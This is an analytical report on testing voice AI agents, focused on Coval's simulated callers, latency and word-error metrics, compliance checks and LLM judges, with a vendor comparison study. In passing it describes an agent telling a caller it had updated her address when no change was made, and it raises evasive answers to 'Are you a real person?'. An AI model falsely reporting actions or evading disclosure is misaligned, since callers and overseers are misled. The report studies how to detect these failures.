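In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, volunteered that it did not have the order number and finished in three turns. Simulators may also reveal too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies in which role-playing models revealed information that their characters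 should not have had.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with better instructions. In 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, but it is relevant to Coval, whose personas are also written instructions. Newer models may not solve the problem either, because outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

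The people in the study were probably not typical customers. They were paid to act out someone else's problem, and the researchers discarded conversations in which an automatic check found that they had not played their part properly. Discarding those conversations may have removed some of the careless and confused behaviour that real agents have to deal with. But real customers are also less likely than the participants to forget what they wanted.

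Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error depends on who the customer is. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed for a simulated customer to those it always completed. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. The rate was 50.6% with US participants who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Everyone typed, so pronunciation cannot explain the difference, and the gap could be wider on the telephone.

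Even where the average was right, the results for individual tasks could be wrong. US participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks the agent had never completed in simulation, and in only 39% of attempts at tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Chance explains part of this mismatch, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Some tasks had no successes by chance and would have had some if they had been run again with the same simulator.

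Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out why they failed. The agent alone caused 49% of the simulated failures but only about 25% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began when the customer misunderstood something or did only part of the task, though an agent that asked the right question might have rescued some of those conversations. A team that tests its agent only in simulation would mostly see the agent's own mistakes and get less practice at helping confused customers.

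Studies of typed conversations cannot measure habits of speech such as interrupting, and in these habits simulated callers are not always too easy on the agent. Wang and colleagues, of the business telephone company Dialpad, examined 20 conversations from τ-Voice. The simulated caller interrupted 219 times in 346 agent turns, or about 11 times per conversation, and murmured something like "mm-hmm" only 13 times. If real callers interrupt less, part of the drop that Ray and colleagues measured when they added turn-taking comes from the simulator's excessive interruptions. Wang and colleagues had no recordings of people for comparison, so the right rate remains unknown, as do the right settings for Coval's timers.

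Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is told to say "um" and "uh". GPT-4o mini put about two-thirds of these at the start of its turn and then spoke fluently to the end. People also hesitate in the middle of a turn, often just before a word they are searching for, and an agent is most likely to mistake those pauses for the end of the turn. When the researchers used simple rules to insert the hesitations instead, only 11% to 16% came at the start.

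A model trained on speech may do better. *SpokenUS* (2026) presents a simulated caller trained on about 1,000 hours of spoken dialogue, with interruptions, hesitations and emotion in the voice. Voice agents scored lower with this caller than with other simulators. Listeners also rated it above the alternatives, which is better evidence of realism because a caller can be difficult without being lifelike.

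### Turning real calls into new scenarios

Defenders of simulation can reply that a test set need not stay artificial, because a company can add failed live calls to it, as Coval encourages. If an employee pauses for a long time halfway through her email address and the agent takes only the first half, the team can write that pause into a scenario or replay the recording to test every later version of the agent.

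Training on real conversations can also make the simulated customer more lifelike. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small language models on 87,677 technical support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen volunteers at the company then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. On a chess-style rating scale, the real conversations scored 1,111 and those from the best trained model 1,103, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4o mini, which was given only instructions, scored 845.

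A classifier trained to tell real conversations from the best model's was still right 97.7% of the time, though some of the clues may have come from the support worker's side, which the model also wrote. When the model wrote only single customer messages within real conversations, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each conversation may be plausible while the collection as a whole has the wrong mix. That would matter for testing, because an agent's success rate depends on how many callers of each kind it gets. Few companies have 87,000 conversations to learn from, and a clinic with a new agent may have a few hundred.

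Callers who hang up early are harder to simulate because their recordings contain so little. Suppose an employee calls the leave line and hangs up after six seconds of greeting. The recording doesn't show what she wanted, so a tester would have to invent her request to write a scenario from it, and replaying her side of the call would produce only silence.

If the company builds its test set only from calls in which someone states a request, it leaves out callers who hang up before stating one. Suppose 150 of 1,000 callers hang up during the greeting, and the agent succeeds with 80% of the rest. The tests could match that 80% exactly, but only 680 of the 1,000 callers, or 68%, would get what they called for.

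Coval lets customers write conditions for hanging up into a persona, so a tester could tell the simulated caller to hang up after six seconds of greeting. But this only checks whether the greeting is longer than six seconds. It would not help the company predict how many real callers will hang up, or which ones.

The best evidence on whether a language model could make that prediction comes from sales. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and real customers, parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. For 374 of the chats, Chen gave a language model the conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then classified both that message and the customer's actual message.

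The simulated messages showed about the right level of interest for customers who went on to buy, but too much for those who did not. For example, the model generated "How much?" where a real parent had written "Busy". Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones.

Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. This nearly removed the error for non-buyers but made the simulated buyers too reluctant. The model lost interest more often, but it did not get better at predicting which customers would. The study covers written conversations in Chinese from one service, and a language model did the classifying, so the effect may be larger or smaller on English phone calls. The data also contains no conversations shorter than six turns, so it does not cover people who leave during the greeting.

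A company can recover some of the missing information from its live calls. If the employee who hung up calls again ten minutes later from the same number, her second call may explain the first, and the team can write a scenario from it. Hang-up times may show which sentence of the greeting drives callers away. The company could also text those who never call back and ask what they wanted.

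## What is measured in a call

Coval measures a test call using its recording, its transcript and, if there is one, its trace. Coval's *Overview* divides the measures into built-in ones and ones that customers define. For some measures, a language model answers a question about the call. Others, such as the wait before a reply or the share of misheard words, are calculations with published definitions, so anyone can work through a calculation by hand and look for calls it would score wrongly.

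### How long the caller waits

According to Coval's *Built-in Metrics*, the company measures latency from the recording with voice activity detection, software that distinguishes speech from silence. Coval's target is under 500 milliseconds for real-time conversation and under two seconds for complex queries.

Half a second is a demanding target. Coval's *Voice AI Latency* (2026), a guide for developers, adds up the delays in a well-optimised agent to get 660 milliseconds. Its "typical" agent takes 1,370, although it describes anything above 1,200 as "perceptibly broken". Coval cites no studies for these limits, and companies' limits differ. Twilio's *Conversation Relay Insights dashboard* flags calls in which the agent took longer than 1.2 seconds to start responding, while Cekura considers anything under two seconds generally good.

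Agents can be much slower than any of these limits. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that negotiate freight rates by playing them recordings of a Mexican haulier. The median wait for an answer was 2.4 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-Live, 2.6 with an agent built on Pipecat and 3.1 with one built on LiveKit. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds. A tool call added about a second to the wait, more than the difference between any two of the agents.

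Pipecat and LiveKit also time their own replies, but the waits they reported were 9% and 22% shorter, respectively, than those the listener experienced. Most of the difference was the time the sound took to travel to and from the agent. The two were almost equally fast by their own figures, but the listener waited nearly half a second longer for LiveKit, whose audio went through a server on the internet while Pipecat ran on the test computer. Coval measures from the recording, so its figures should include most of this delay.

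Measured latency also depends on what counts as a reply. GPT-Live sometimes opened with a filler such as "one second", so its median wait was 2.1 seconds to the first sound and 2.4 seconds to the first real content. Coval's definition, as worded, would end the measurement at the filler. Fillers are useful because they show callers that the agent has heard them, but an agent that said "one second" immediately and then took six seconds to find an appointment would be recorded as having very low latency.

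Averages can hide the worst waits. In this invented example, two agents each reply ten times.

| | Waits in seconds | Average | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Agent B | 0.6 nine times, 5.6 once | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

Agent B's caller will probably say "Hello?" or hang up during the 5.6-second pause, even though the averages are equal and agent B has the better median. Coval's guide calls average latency "misleading" for this reason and recommends percentiles. The 95th percentile, for example, is the wait that 95% of replies do not exceed. For the three freight agents it was between 4.6 and 4.8 seconds, and it was longest for GPT-Live, which had the shortest median.

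The guide says that if the 99th percentile is three seconds, one call in a hundred is badly broken. That is true only if each call contributes a single wait. If the percentile covers individual replies and long waits fall at random, about 18% of calls with 20 replies would contain at least one wait that long (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### Interruptions and silences

Coval counts an interruption whenever the agent starts to speak before the caller has finished, and reports the number per minute. An agent that interrupts three times in a two-minute call scores 1.5. If it also read out long lists and the call lasted four minutes, the same three interruptions would score 0.75. Cekura divides by the number of turns instead of by minutes, so longer turns don't lower the score.

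Interruptions and latency need to be interpreted together. If a developer reduces latency by making the agent answer sooner after the caller goes quiet, the agent will mistake more pauses for the end of a turn. Coval's guide recommends 200 to 400 milliseconds of silence before the agent responds, and warns that less than 200 risks cutting callers off.

The interruption rate doesn't count the times the caller talks over the agent, which can do more damage. Popoca Moran and colleagues had their recorded haulier say "uh-huh" or "ok" while the agent was speaking, as people do to show they are listening. On their default settings, the Pipecat and LiveKit agents stopped at almost every one of these. In 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, the agent took an "ok" as acceptance and registered a deal. GPT-Live never did this. The numbers are small, but a company whose agent can close deals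 would want to know about even one such call, and neither latency nor the interruption rate would show it.

Coval detects a failure to respond by looking for a long silence between two consecutive turns by the caller, and it treats any occurrence as a critical failure. Its documentation gives the minimum silence as three seconds, but a few lines later gives a default of five. The difference matters for calls like the one in which Mei Patel accepted a jigsaw, heard nothing for five seconds and moved on to her address. A three-second threshold would catch that silence, but a five-second one might not. Cekura's nearest equivalent waits ten seconds by default and would miss it.

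The result also depends on the caller's patience. If Mei Patel had stayed silent until the agent answered, there would have been no second turn, so the result would have been one very long latency rather than a failure to respond. A company that tests with patient simulated callers may therefore see fewer of these failures than it will with real callers.

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares what a speech recogniser wrote with a reference transcript, which serves as the correct version. Software lines up the two texts so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other, and then calculates:

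WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference. Coval rates a WER below 0.10 as excellent and one from 0.10 to 0.30 as acceptable for most conversational agents. It warns that errors may significantly affect understanding when the WER is above 0.30.

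Suppose a bank customer says "Please transfer fifteen dollars to my savings account" and the recogniser writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen". One of the eight words is wrong, so the WER is 1/8, or 0.125. On Coval's scale this is acceptable, but the bank would transfer $35 too much. If the recogniser had got the amount right but added an "uh" and left out "my", the WER would have been 2/8, or 0.25, even though the transfer would have been correct. In a longer call where the customer says 200 words and "fifty" is the only error, the WER falls to 0.005.

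The freight negotiations show the same thing with real recognisers. All three agents had an overall WER that Coval would call excellent (6.0% for Pipecat, 4.9% for LiveKit and 1.5% for GPT-Live). For sums of money alone, Popoca Moran and colleagues found error rates of 13.0%, 12.6% and 2.9%. One person recorded all the haulier's lines, so the exact figures may not hold for other voices.

Errors in names have a similarly small effect on WER. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven recognisers on English messages that one person dictated. With no custom vocabulary added, Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed 81% of the words in names correctly, compared with 91% of other words. But only 183 of the 10,776 words were in names, so this gap added 0.2 percentage points to its WER.

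Recognisers with similar WERs can also have different weaknesses. In a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser scored 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's WER rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left words out, while OpenAI's rose to only 8.8%. A clinic that chose between them using only the quiet-room recordings would not find out how well they transcribe patients who lower their voices to describe a symptom at work.

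One remedy is to count only the details that matter. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses the entity error rate, the share of names, medical terms and similar items that the recogniser gets at least partly wrong. If it writes "Emily Mark" for "Emily Marc", the whole name counts as wrong, even though one of the two words is correct. Cekura counts every word but weights each error by how much the word matters, so a misheard "the" barely affects the score.

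A voice agent can get most individual details right and still make a mistake in many calls that require several. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a benchmark in which voice agents collect details from callers, the agents got 75% of individual details right in calls that required three, but they got all three right in only 53% of those calls. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 42% (0.75 cubed), so the mistakes tended to cluster in the same calls.

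### When the reference is wrong

Coval measures word error rate (WER) in two main ways. The first compares the transcript from the agent's own speech recogniser, which the company must send in a trace, with Coval's transcription of the simulated caller. The second compares the existing transcript of the call with a new transcription that Coval makes from the recording. By default, the second version scores only the agent's turns, so a company needs the first to check whether its agent heard "fifty".

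In both versions, another speech recogniser produces the reference. If both recognisers wrongly hear "fifty", the comparison misses the error. If only Coval's mishears, the error is counted against the agent's recogniser. Suppose a caller says 1,000 words and each recogniser gets 40 wrong, including 20 for which both write the same wrong word. The comparison finds 40 differences, and the resulting WER of 4% happens to be right. But 20 of those differences are Coval's mistakes, which an engineer would review needlessly, and 20 of the agent's mistakes are missing.

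Simulations can avoid this problem because an AI program writes the caller's lines, and Cekura uses those known words as its reference. Coval solves it for replays by letting customers supply a correct transcript when they upload a recording. Nobody has the correct text of a live call in advance, and Cekura, too, relies on machine transcripts for those calls.

A human-checked reference can follow either the script or what the speaker actually said, including repeated words and corrections. Mansoor and colleagues scored the same transcripts against both, and Google's Gemini had a WER of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the actual speech. The script is the better standard for someone dictating an email, but actual speech is better for testing a voice agent, which has to capture the correction when a caller gives the wrong email address and then changes it.

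Coval also filters the errors in its second version before it reports a WER. One filter drops a substitution if the two words are at least 0.8 similar on a scale from 0 to 1, so "color" for "colour" does not count. Coval does not give its similarity formula. A common one divides the number of letter changes by the length of the longer word and subtracts the result from 1. With that formula, the filter would treat these pairs as follows.

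| Spoken | Transcribed | Similarity | Counts as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | color | 0.83 | No |
| Hansen | Hanson | 0.83 | No |
| hyperglycaemia | hypoglycaemia | 0.86 | No |
| Marc | Mark | 0.75 | Yes |
| fifteen | fifty | 0.57 | Yes |

The filter would catch the wrong transfer but miss a wrong surname or a mix-up between high and low blood sugar. No threshold on this formula could ignore the harmless spelling of "colour" and still catch "Hanson". A second filter ignores wrong or missing words when the reference recogniser was less than 80% confident. That removes some false errors, but recognisers are probably least confident about unusual names, which are among the most important words for an agent to get right. Customers can turn both filters off, and a bank or a clinic would have good reason to.

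### Faults in the agent's voice

Speech synthesis can fail in ways that a transcript does not show, even when the words are right. Coval checks the recording for several such faults, including loops, in which the synthesis gets stuck and repeats a piece of sound. Coval counts a loop only if it lasts at least a second, repeats at least three times and has almost the same pitch each time. These conditions should exclude most deliberate repetition, such as reading a booking code again, but they also exclude a phrase that the agent stutters only twice.

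An agent's voice can also drift until it sounds like a different person. Coval's software turns short pieces of speech into lists of numbers that represent the speaker's voice, and measures how far they move from those for the first 15 seconds. On its scale from 0 to 1, changes below 0.2 are normal, and most listeners can hear those above 0.3 or 0.4. The software also compares the voice with the average of a moving 30-second window, which helps it catch sudden changes. Neither comparison can detect a wrong voice that stays the same throughout the call.

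Coval combines eight such checks into a single score, where 1.0 means clean speech and 0.8 or higher is labeled "Good". Because the score is a weighted average, a call can score well despite one serious fault. Coval does not publish the weights, but if they were equal, a call with the worst possible voice drift and no other fault would score 0.875. A company would do better to set a limit for each fault than to rely on the combined score.

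Coval's test for a natural tone is less convincing. It measures the percentage of "pitched content" above 300 hertz (vibrations per second). Coval rates more than 40% as "very natural / expressive" and less than 20% as "robotic / flat".

A man with a deep voice might speak at a pitch of about 100 hertz. If the measure is the share of speech with a pitch above 300 hertz, as Coval's description of a customisable version suggests, he scores zero and counts as robotic. If it is the share of sound energy above 300 hertz, his overtones from 400 hertz upwards count towards his score. On the simple assumption that an overtone's energy falls with the square of its number, they contain about a sixth of the total, so he still counts as robotic. On the same assumption, a woman speaking at 200 hertz would score just under 40%, or "acceptably natural". The shape of the mouth changes these figures from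 one vowel to the next, but on either reading the measure favours higher voices and would give a steady electronic buzz at 400 hertz a score of 100%.

A broader measure of voice quality has four components, one of which has a milder form of the same bias. It lowers a voice's score for monotony if the standard deviation of its pitch is less than 15 hertz. A variation of two semitones is about 12 hertz for a voice at 100 hertz and 24 for one at 200, so two equally expressive speakers can get different scores. A company that has chosen a deep voice for its agent should compare it with recordings of deep human voices before changing anything.

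None of these checks would detect the wrong words spoken in a clear, natural voice. A tester can find such errors only by comparing the audio with the agent's intended text, as Bogavelli and colleagues do. Their instructions give the example of $150 spoken as "$115".

### Turning a legal duty into a check

Many companies must make sure that their agents say certain things and avoid others. Coval can check this by searching the transcript for a pattern of words. In one of its examples, a call passes only if the agent's first message contains "this call may be recorded". A check can also fail a call if the agent says "guarantee", "promise" or "definitely". This kind of check is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores meaning. It would fail an agent that said "I can't promise that" and pass one that said "You will certainly get your money back".

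The duty to tell callers that they are speaking to an AI is a good test of the method. In the European Union, this duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, including that year's amendments. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under paragraph 5, the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction.

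The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Older systems got extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, so a clinic that builds its own voice agent is a provider. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

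The law does not prescribe specific wording. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a spoken statement at the start of a call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, so a greeting such as "Hello, I'm Anna, your virtual assistant" is risky.

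To turn this into a check, a company could require the letters "AI" in the agent's first message. If it also told the software to ignore capitals, as Coval's own examples do, "Thank you for waiting" would pass, because "waiting" contains those letters. Requiring "AI" as a separate word fixes that, but "I am not an AI" would still pass, and "You are speaking to a computer, not a person" would fail even though it tells the caller what she needs to know. It is more reliable to choose a sentence in advance and search for that exact wording. A lawyer then needs to approve it only once, and any change the language model makes to it will fail the check.

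If a caller says "Hello?" over the greeting and the agent stops, a transcript of the agent's generated text may contain words that it never spoke. Checking the recording, or a transcript made from it, avoids this mistake.

Checking the greeting also tests only part of the duty to disclose. According to the guidelines, a single notice is enough in most cases, but reminders are likely to be needed in riskier ones, including health advice and complaints. The agent must also say it is an AI when asked. A company can test this by having the simulated caller ask, halfway through the call, "Are you a real person?" Honest and evasive answers can take too many forms for a list of patterns to cover, so a person or a language model has to judge the reply.

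## The automatic judge and how well it agrees with people

Coval uses an automatic judge for questions that cannot be answered by searching a call for specific words. The judge is a large language model (LLM) that takes the transcript or audio of a call and answers a preset question about it. Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge can answer yes or no, choose from a list of categories or give a number, such as a score for empathy.

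A judge that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by marking a good call as bad, which sends engineers looking for a problem that doesn't exist. It can also miss a fault by marking a bad call as good, and the fault then reaches customers.

### One question and its conditions

Coval's guide to writing judge questions includes the example "did the assistant successfully resolve the user's primary issue or concern?" The judge should answer yes if any of seven conditions holds. For instance, the caller may confirm that the problem is solved, or the agent may complete a requested action and the caller acknowledge it. The answer is also yes if nobody raises a problem. Seven other conditions call for a no, such as the caller repeating a question after getting an answer, or the agent transferring the call without trying to solve the problem.

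Spelling out the conditions leaves the judge less room for interpretation, but some ordinary calls still get the wrong answer. In the failed τ-Voice call, the agent told Mei Patel that it had updated the address on her order, and she thanked it. The transcript meets a yes condition, although the agent had not changed the order. A call also counts as resolved if the caller hangs up during the greeting, because they haven't raised a problem. If a caller asks for a human and gets one immediately, the call counts as a failure.

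The two lists can also conflict. If a caller has to ask a question twice, then gets a good answer and says "Perfect, thank you", the call meets a condition on each list. The judge's question doesn't include a rule for which list takes priority, so the judge might pass the call in one run and fail it in the next.

Better wording would fix most of these cases, but in Mei Patel's case the judge needs more evidence. Coval lets customers add the trace, the log of the agent's internal steps, to what the judge reads. In the guide's example, which is close to her call, the judge should answer no if the agent said "I've updated your address" and the trace shows no matching tool call. If the agent sent no trace, the setting has no effect and the judge has only the transcript. A company that accidentally stopped sending traces could therefore see its results improve.

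Coval also offers a check that needs no judge. After the call, its software queries the company's own system and compares the returned value with the expected one. This is the better test for a changed address or a cancelled booking, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent says.

### Questions that cause errors

Coval advises customers to ask about one observable thing at a time. Its guide shows a badly written question about whether the agent asked for the customer's contact method, current plan "or" billing preferences, followed by conditions that require all three. An agent that asked for only two satisfies the question but fails the conditions. The corrected version states clearly that the agent must ask for all three, though it keeps the "or" in the question.

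Another example has a fault that the guide does not mention. The judge must check whether the agent collected an account number, a name and a security answer before processing a request. If the caller refuses to give them, the judge must answer no, whatever the reason. It would therefore fail an agent that politely declined to continue without the security answer, even though a bank would want the agent to do that. A more capable language model wouldn't prevent this false alarm, since it would be following the same instructions.

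Customers can also list several criteria, such as the expected behaviours attached to a scenario, and have the judge mark each one as met, not met or unknown. "Unknown" means the transcript contains too little evidence, and Coval says the usual cause is a vague criterion. For example, "Agent explains the fees" is vague, and it is easier to check whether the agent states the monthly fee and when it is due.

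A customer can limit the judge to part of a call, such as the agent's words or the last three turns, to save money and remove distractions. But in Coval's leave-booking scenario, the caller corrects her email address, so a judge given only the agent's words could not check whether the agent had read back the right one.

One of Coval's templates has the judge answer no when the outcome is unclear. This makes the judge less likely to miss faults but more likely to raise false alarms. That may be sensible for an identity check, where a mistake could let a stranger into an account, but it would understate an agent's overall pass rate.

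### How people correct the judge

Coval's customers can have people check the judge's answers. According to Coval's *human review*, a reviewer goes through the conversation and can replace a wrong verdict. Coval's *improving metrics with human review* describes two kinds of project. In a shared project, each call gets one human label per question, and reviewers see any label a colleague has already entered. In an individual project, reviewers work separately.

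Sharing labels saves time, but a reviewer who sees a colleague's "yes" may simply accept it. Separate labels also show how often reviewers disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match them. If two reviewers give different answers on one call in ten, no judge can agree with both on more than nine calls in ten.

The next step is to rewrite the question. *Improve Metric*, a set of instructions from Coval for AI assistants on skills.sh, describes how. The assistant collects the human labels and the judge's verdicts for the same calls and calculates how often they agree. For each disagreement, it reads the transcript, the reviewer's notes and, if available, the judge's explanation. It looks for patterns, such as a judge that is always too strict or a question that ignores a common situation. Then it proposes new wording, which a person must approve.

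Plushcap's summary of a Coval post from 11 June describes a case in which human review helped. An agent that made outgoing calls appeared to be breaking a compliance rule, but human reviewers found that the judge's question was incomplete. After the question was rewritten, the judge's verdicts came closer to those of the reviewers. Without the review, engineers might have tried to fix an agent that was already working.

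When most calls are good, though, a poor judge can still have a high agreement rate. Suppose people rate 90 calls good and 10 bad, and the judge passes all the good ones and eight of the bad ones. It agrees with people on 92 of the 100 calls but misses eight of the ten bad ones. Coval's guide recommends aiming for more than 90% consistency across similar evaluations, but a judge can be consistent and still make the same mistake every time.

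Coval can add calls to a review project automatically when they meet a condition. A team that reviews only the calls the judge marked as failed will find false alarms but no missed faults, because those are all in calls that passed. The team also needs to review a random sample of the calls that passed.

Human reviewers may also be wrong, so the procedure on skills.sh lets a user change human labels to match the judge. This makes sense if someone has rechecked the call and found that the reviewer made a mistake. But every change raises the agreement rate, whether or not the new label is right. Someone who relabelled every disagreement would reach 100% without improving the judge.

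A new question will also tend to do better on the calls that inspired it than on others. The suggested procedure after a rewrite is to run fresh simulations and start a new review project, which gives a more reliable agreement rate.

### A comparison of three companies' simulated callers

In November 2025, five authors published a study comparing Coval with two competitors, Cekura and Evalion. The first part tested the simulated callers and the second tested the judges. Evalion, which employed three of the five authors, came first in both.

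In the first part of the study, the three companies' simulated callers phoned the same support agent, which the company Sei had built to answer questions about software for closing home loans. Each company made 45 calls, one for each combination of 15 scenarios and three personas (angry, hurried and cooperative).

The researchers then grouped the calls into 135 pairs so that participants could compare two companies on the same combination. Ten people heard each pair without knowing which companies had made the calls, and answered 16 questions about which caller was, for example, more natural or more patient. In total they made 21,600 judgements (135 × 10 × 16).

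| | Evalion | Coval | Cekura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the scenario | 63.7 | 49.1 | 37.2 |
| Sounding human | 62.1 | 46.8 | 41.1 |
| Matching the persona | 57.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Overall | 61.3 | 48.9 | 43.0 |
| Combinations won, out of 45 | 26 | 12 | 7 |

In the first two rows, each score is the percentage of available points a company won, with one point each time a participant preferred its call and half a point for a tie. The three companies' scores therefore always average 50, and Coval's 49.1 means its caller was about average in this group at following the scenario. The study included no human callers for comparison, so the scores don't show how lifelike any of the three sounded.

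Evalion came first under all eight scoring methods tested, and on easy, medium and hard scenarios alike. Using only five people's answers per pair instead of ten barely changed the scores.

The choice of scenarios is a greater weakness. A language model wrote 30 candidates, and the authors picked 15 by hand after trial runs with all three companies. They wanted a balance of easy and hard scenarios, but some of them worked for one competitor, and they had already seen how each company did.

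One scoring rule is also odd. The instructions for the cooperative caller, Chloe, describe her as "clear", yet a company gained credit when participants found its Chloe less clear and concise than a competitor's. The rule affected only the persona scores, on which the companies were closest.

### The judges' mistakes

In the second part of the study, ten people heard at least 80% of each of 60 simulated calls and answered five yes-or-no questions about the agent. The majority answer counted as correct. Each company's automatic judges then answered the same questions from the transcripts, giving 300 verdicts per company. Evalion's verdicts were correct 86.7% of the time, Cekura's 75.7% and Coval's 62.7%.

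The study also reports precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier. A "positive" verdict means the agent did well. Precision is therefore the share of calls the judge passed that people also considered good, and recall is the share of good calls that the judge passed. Low recall means many false alarms, because the judge failed many calls that were good.

Cekura's perfect precision on three questions means that every call its judge passed on those questions was good. The study wrongly concludes that this lets teams trust the problems Cekura flags "with minimal false positives", but precision here doesn't measure whether the calls it failed were bad. On the question of whether the agent's answers were consistent, the judge failed 22 calls, and people considered 19 of them good.

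The study's results table doesn't list these numbers, but its percentages are precise enough to work them out. On consistency, Coval's judge had an accuracy of 0.467, which means 28 of its 60 verdicts were correct and 32 were wrong. Its precision was 1, so it passed no bad calls, and all 32 errors were good calls that it failed. If G is the number of good calls, the judge passed G − 32 of them. Its recall was 0.439, so (G − 32)/G = 0.439 and G is 57.

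So 57 of the calls were good and three were bad. Coval's judge passed 25 of the good calls and caught all three bad ones. Evalion's judge passed 54 of the good calls but caught only one of the bad ones.

The same method works for the other four questions. For each question, the three companies' figures imply the same number of good calls, and the reconstructed counts reproduce every published percentage. The table below gives each company's number of false alarms, followed by the number of faults it caught.

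| Did the agent ... | Good calls | Bad calls | Coval | Cekura | Evalion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end the call properly? | 46 | 14 | 9 / 7 | 8 / 9 | 0 / 5 |
| avoid repeating itself? | 53 | 7 | 25 / 7 | 13 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| move the conversation forward? | 56 | 4 | 16 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| stay consistent? | 57 | 3 | 32 / 3 | 19 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| reach the expected outcome? | 47 | 13 | 22 / 12 | 11 / 8 | 9 / 6 |
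| All five questions | 259 | 41 | 104 / 33 | 63 / 31 | 21 / 22 |

Coval's judges caught the most faults, 33 of 41, but also gave a false alarm for 40% of the good verdicts. Evalion's gave a false alarm for only 8% but missed 19 faults, compared with eight for Coval and ten for Cekura. The study concludes that a company running 1,000 tests a day would miss between 80 and 400 defects depending on the platform it chose, and based on the study's figures, it would miss the most with Evalion.

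Evalion's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. A judge that answered "good" every time would have been right in 259 of the 300 cases, compared with Evalion's 260. The paper acknowledges that accuracy misleads when most calls are good, so it prefers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But the judge that always answered "good" would catch no faults and still average 0.925 on F1, slightly above Evalion's 0.919.

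Which judge is most useful depends on how much false alarms and missed faults matter to the user. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking Coval's 137 alarms would take more than 11 hours and uncover 33 faults. Checking Evalion's 43 would take about three and a half hours and uncover 22. A restaurant might accept missing the other 11 faults to save nearly eight hours, while a clinic might prefer to spend the extra time finding them.

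These rates are uncertain because they are based on only 41 faults. Even if the faults were independent, the 95% range for the share caught would be about 66% to 90% for Coval and 39% to 68% for Evalion. The faults are not fully independent, because one bad call can fail several questions.

People also disagreed about many of the calls with faults. In 45 of the 60 calls, at least 80% of the listeners gave the same answer to every yes-or-no question. The same calculation, applied to the study's separate results for these calls, finds only 13 faults. The other 28 were in the 15 more disputed calls, where a judge that "missed" a fault may have given the same answer as a large minority of the listeners. Disagreement explains much less of Coval's false alarms, because 71 of the 104 came from the 45 calls on which people largely agreed.

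The wording of the questions may explain more. Coval's built-in questions on repetition, progress and ending the call produced 50 of the false alarms. The questions the researchers wrote, on consistency and the expected outcome, produced the other 54. The study doesn't mention rewriting the questions based on human labels, which Coval recommends for this problem. A rule like the one in Coval's template, to answer no when in doubt, would produce the same pattern of errors, though the built-in questions may not have contained it.

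The judges also predicted how satisfied a customer would be on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Evalion's predictions differed from the human ratings by 0.54 points, Cekura's by 0.76 and Coval's by 0.78. The difference between Cekura and Coval could easily be due to chance.

All the calls involved one agent in one line of business, and the researchers expected Coval's and Cekura's performance to change as the companies developed their products. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to Coval's current judges. They do show that a judge can reject two in five good calls without anyone noticing until people check its answers.

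### Judges that hear the recording

In the study, people heard the calls, but the automatic judges had only the transcripts. Coval also offers judges that receive the audio with the transcript. In one of its examples, the judge checks whether the agent's voice softened when the caller was upset. Coval advises customers to name the speaker and describe what they want to hear, such as a calm, even pace with no audible frustration, rather than a "good tone".

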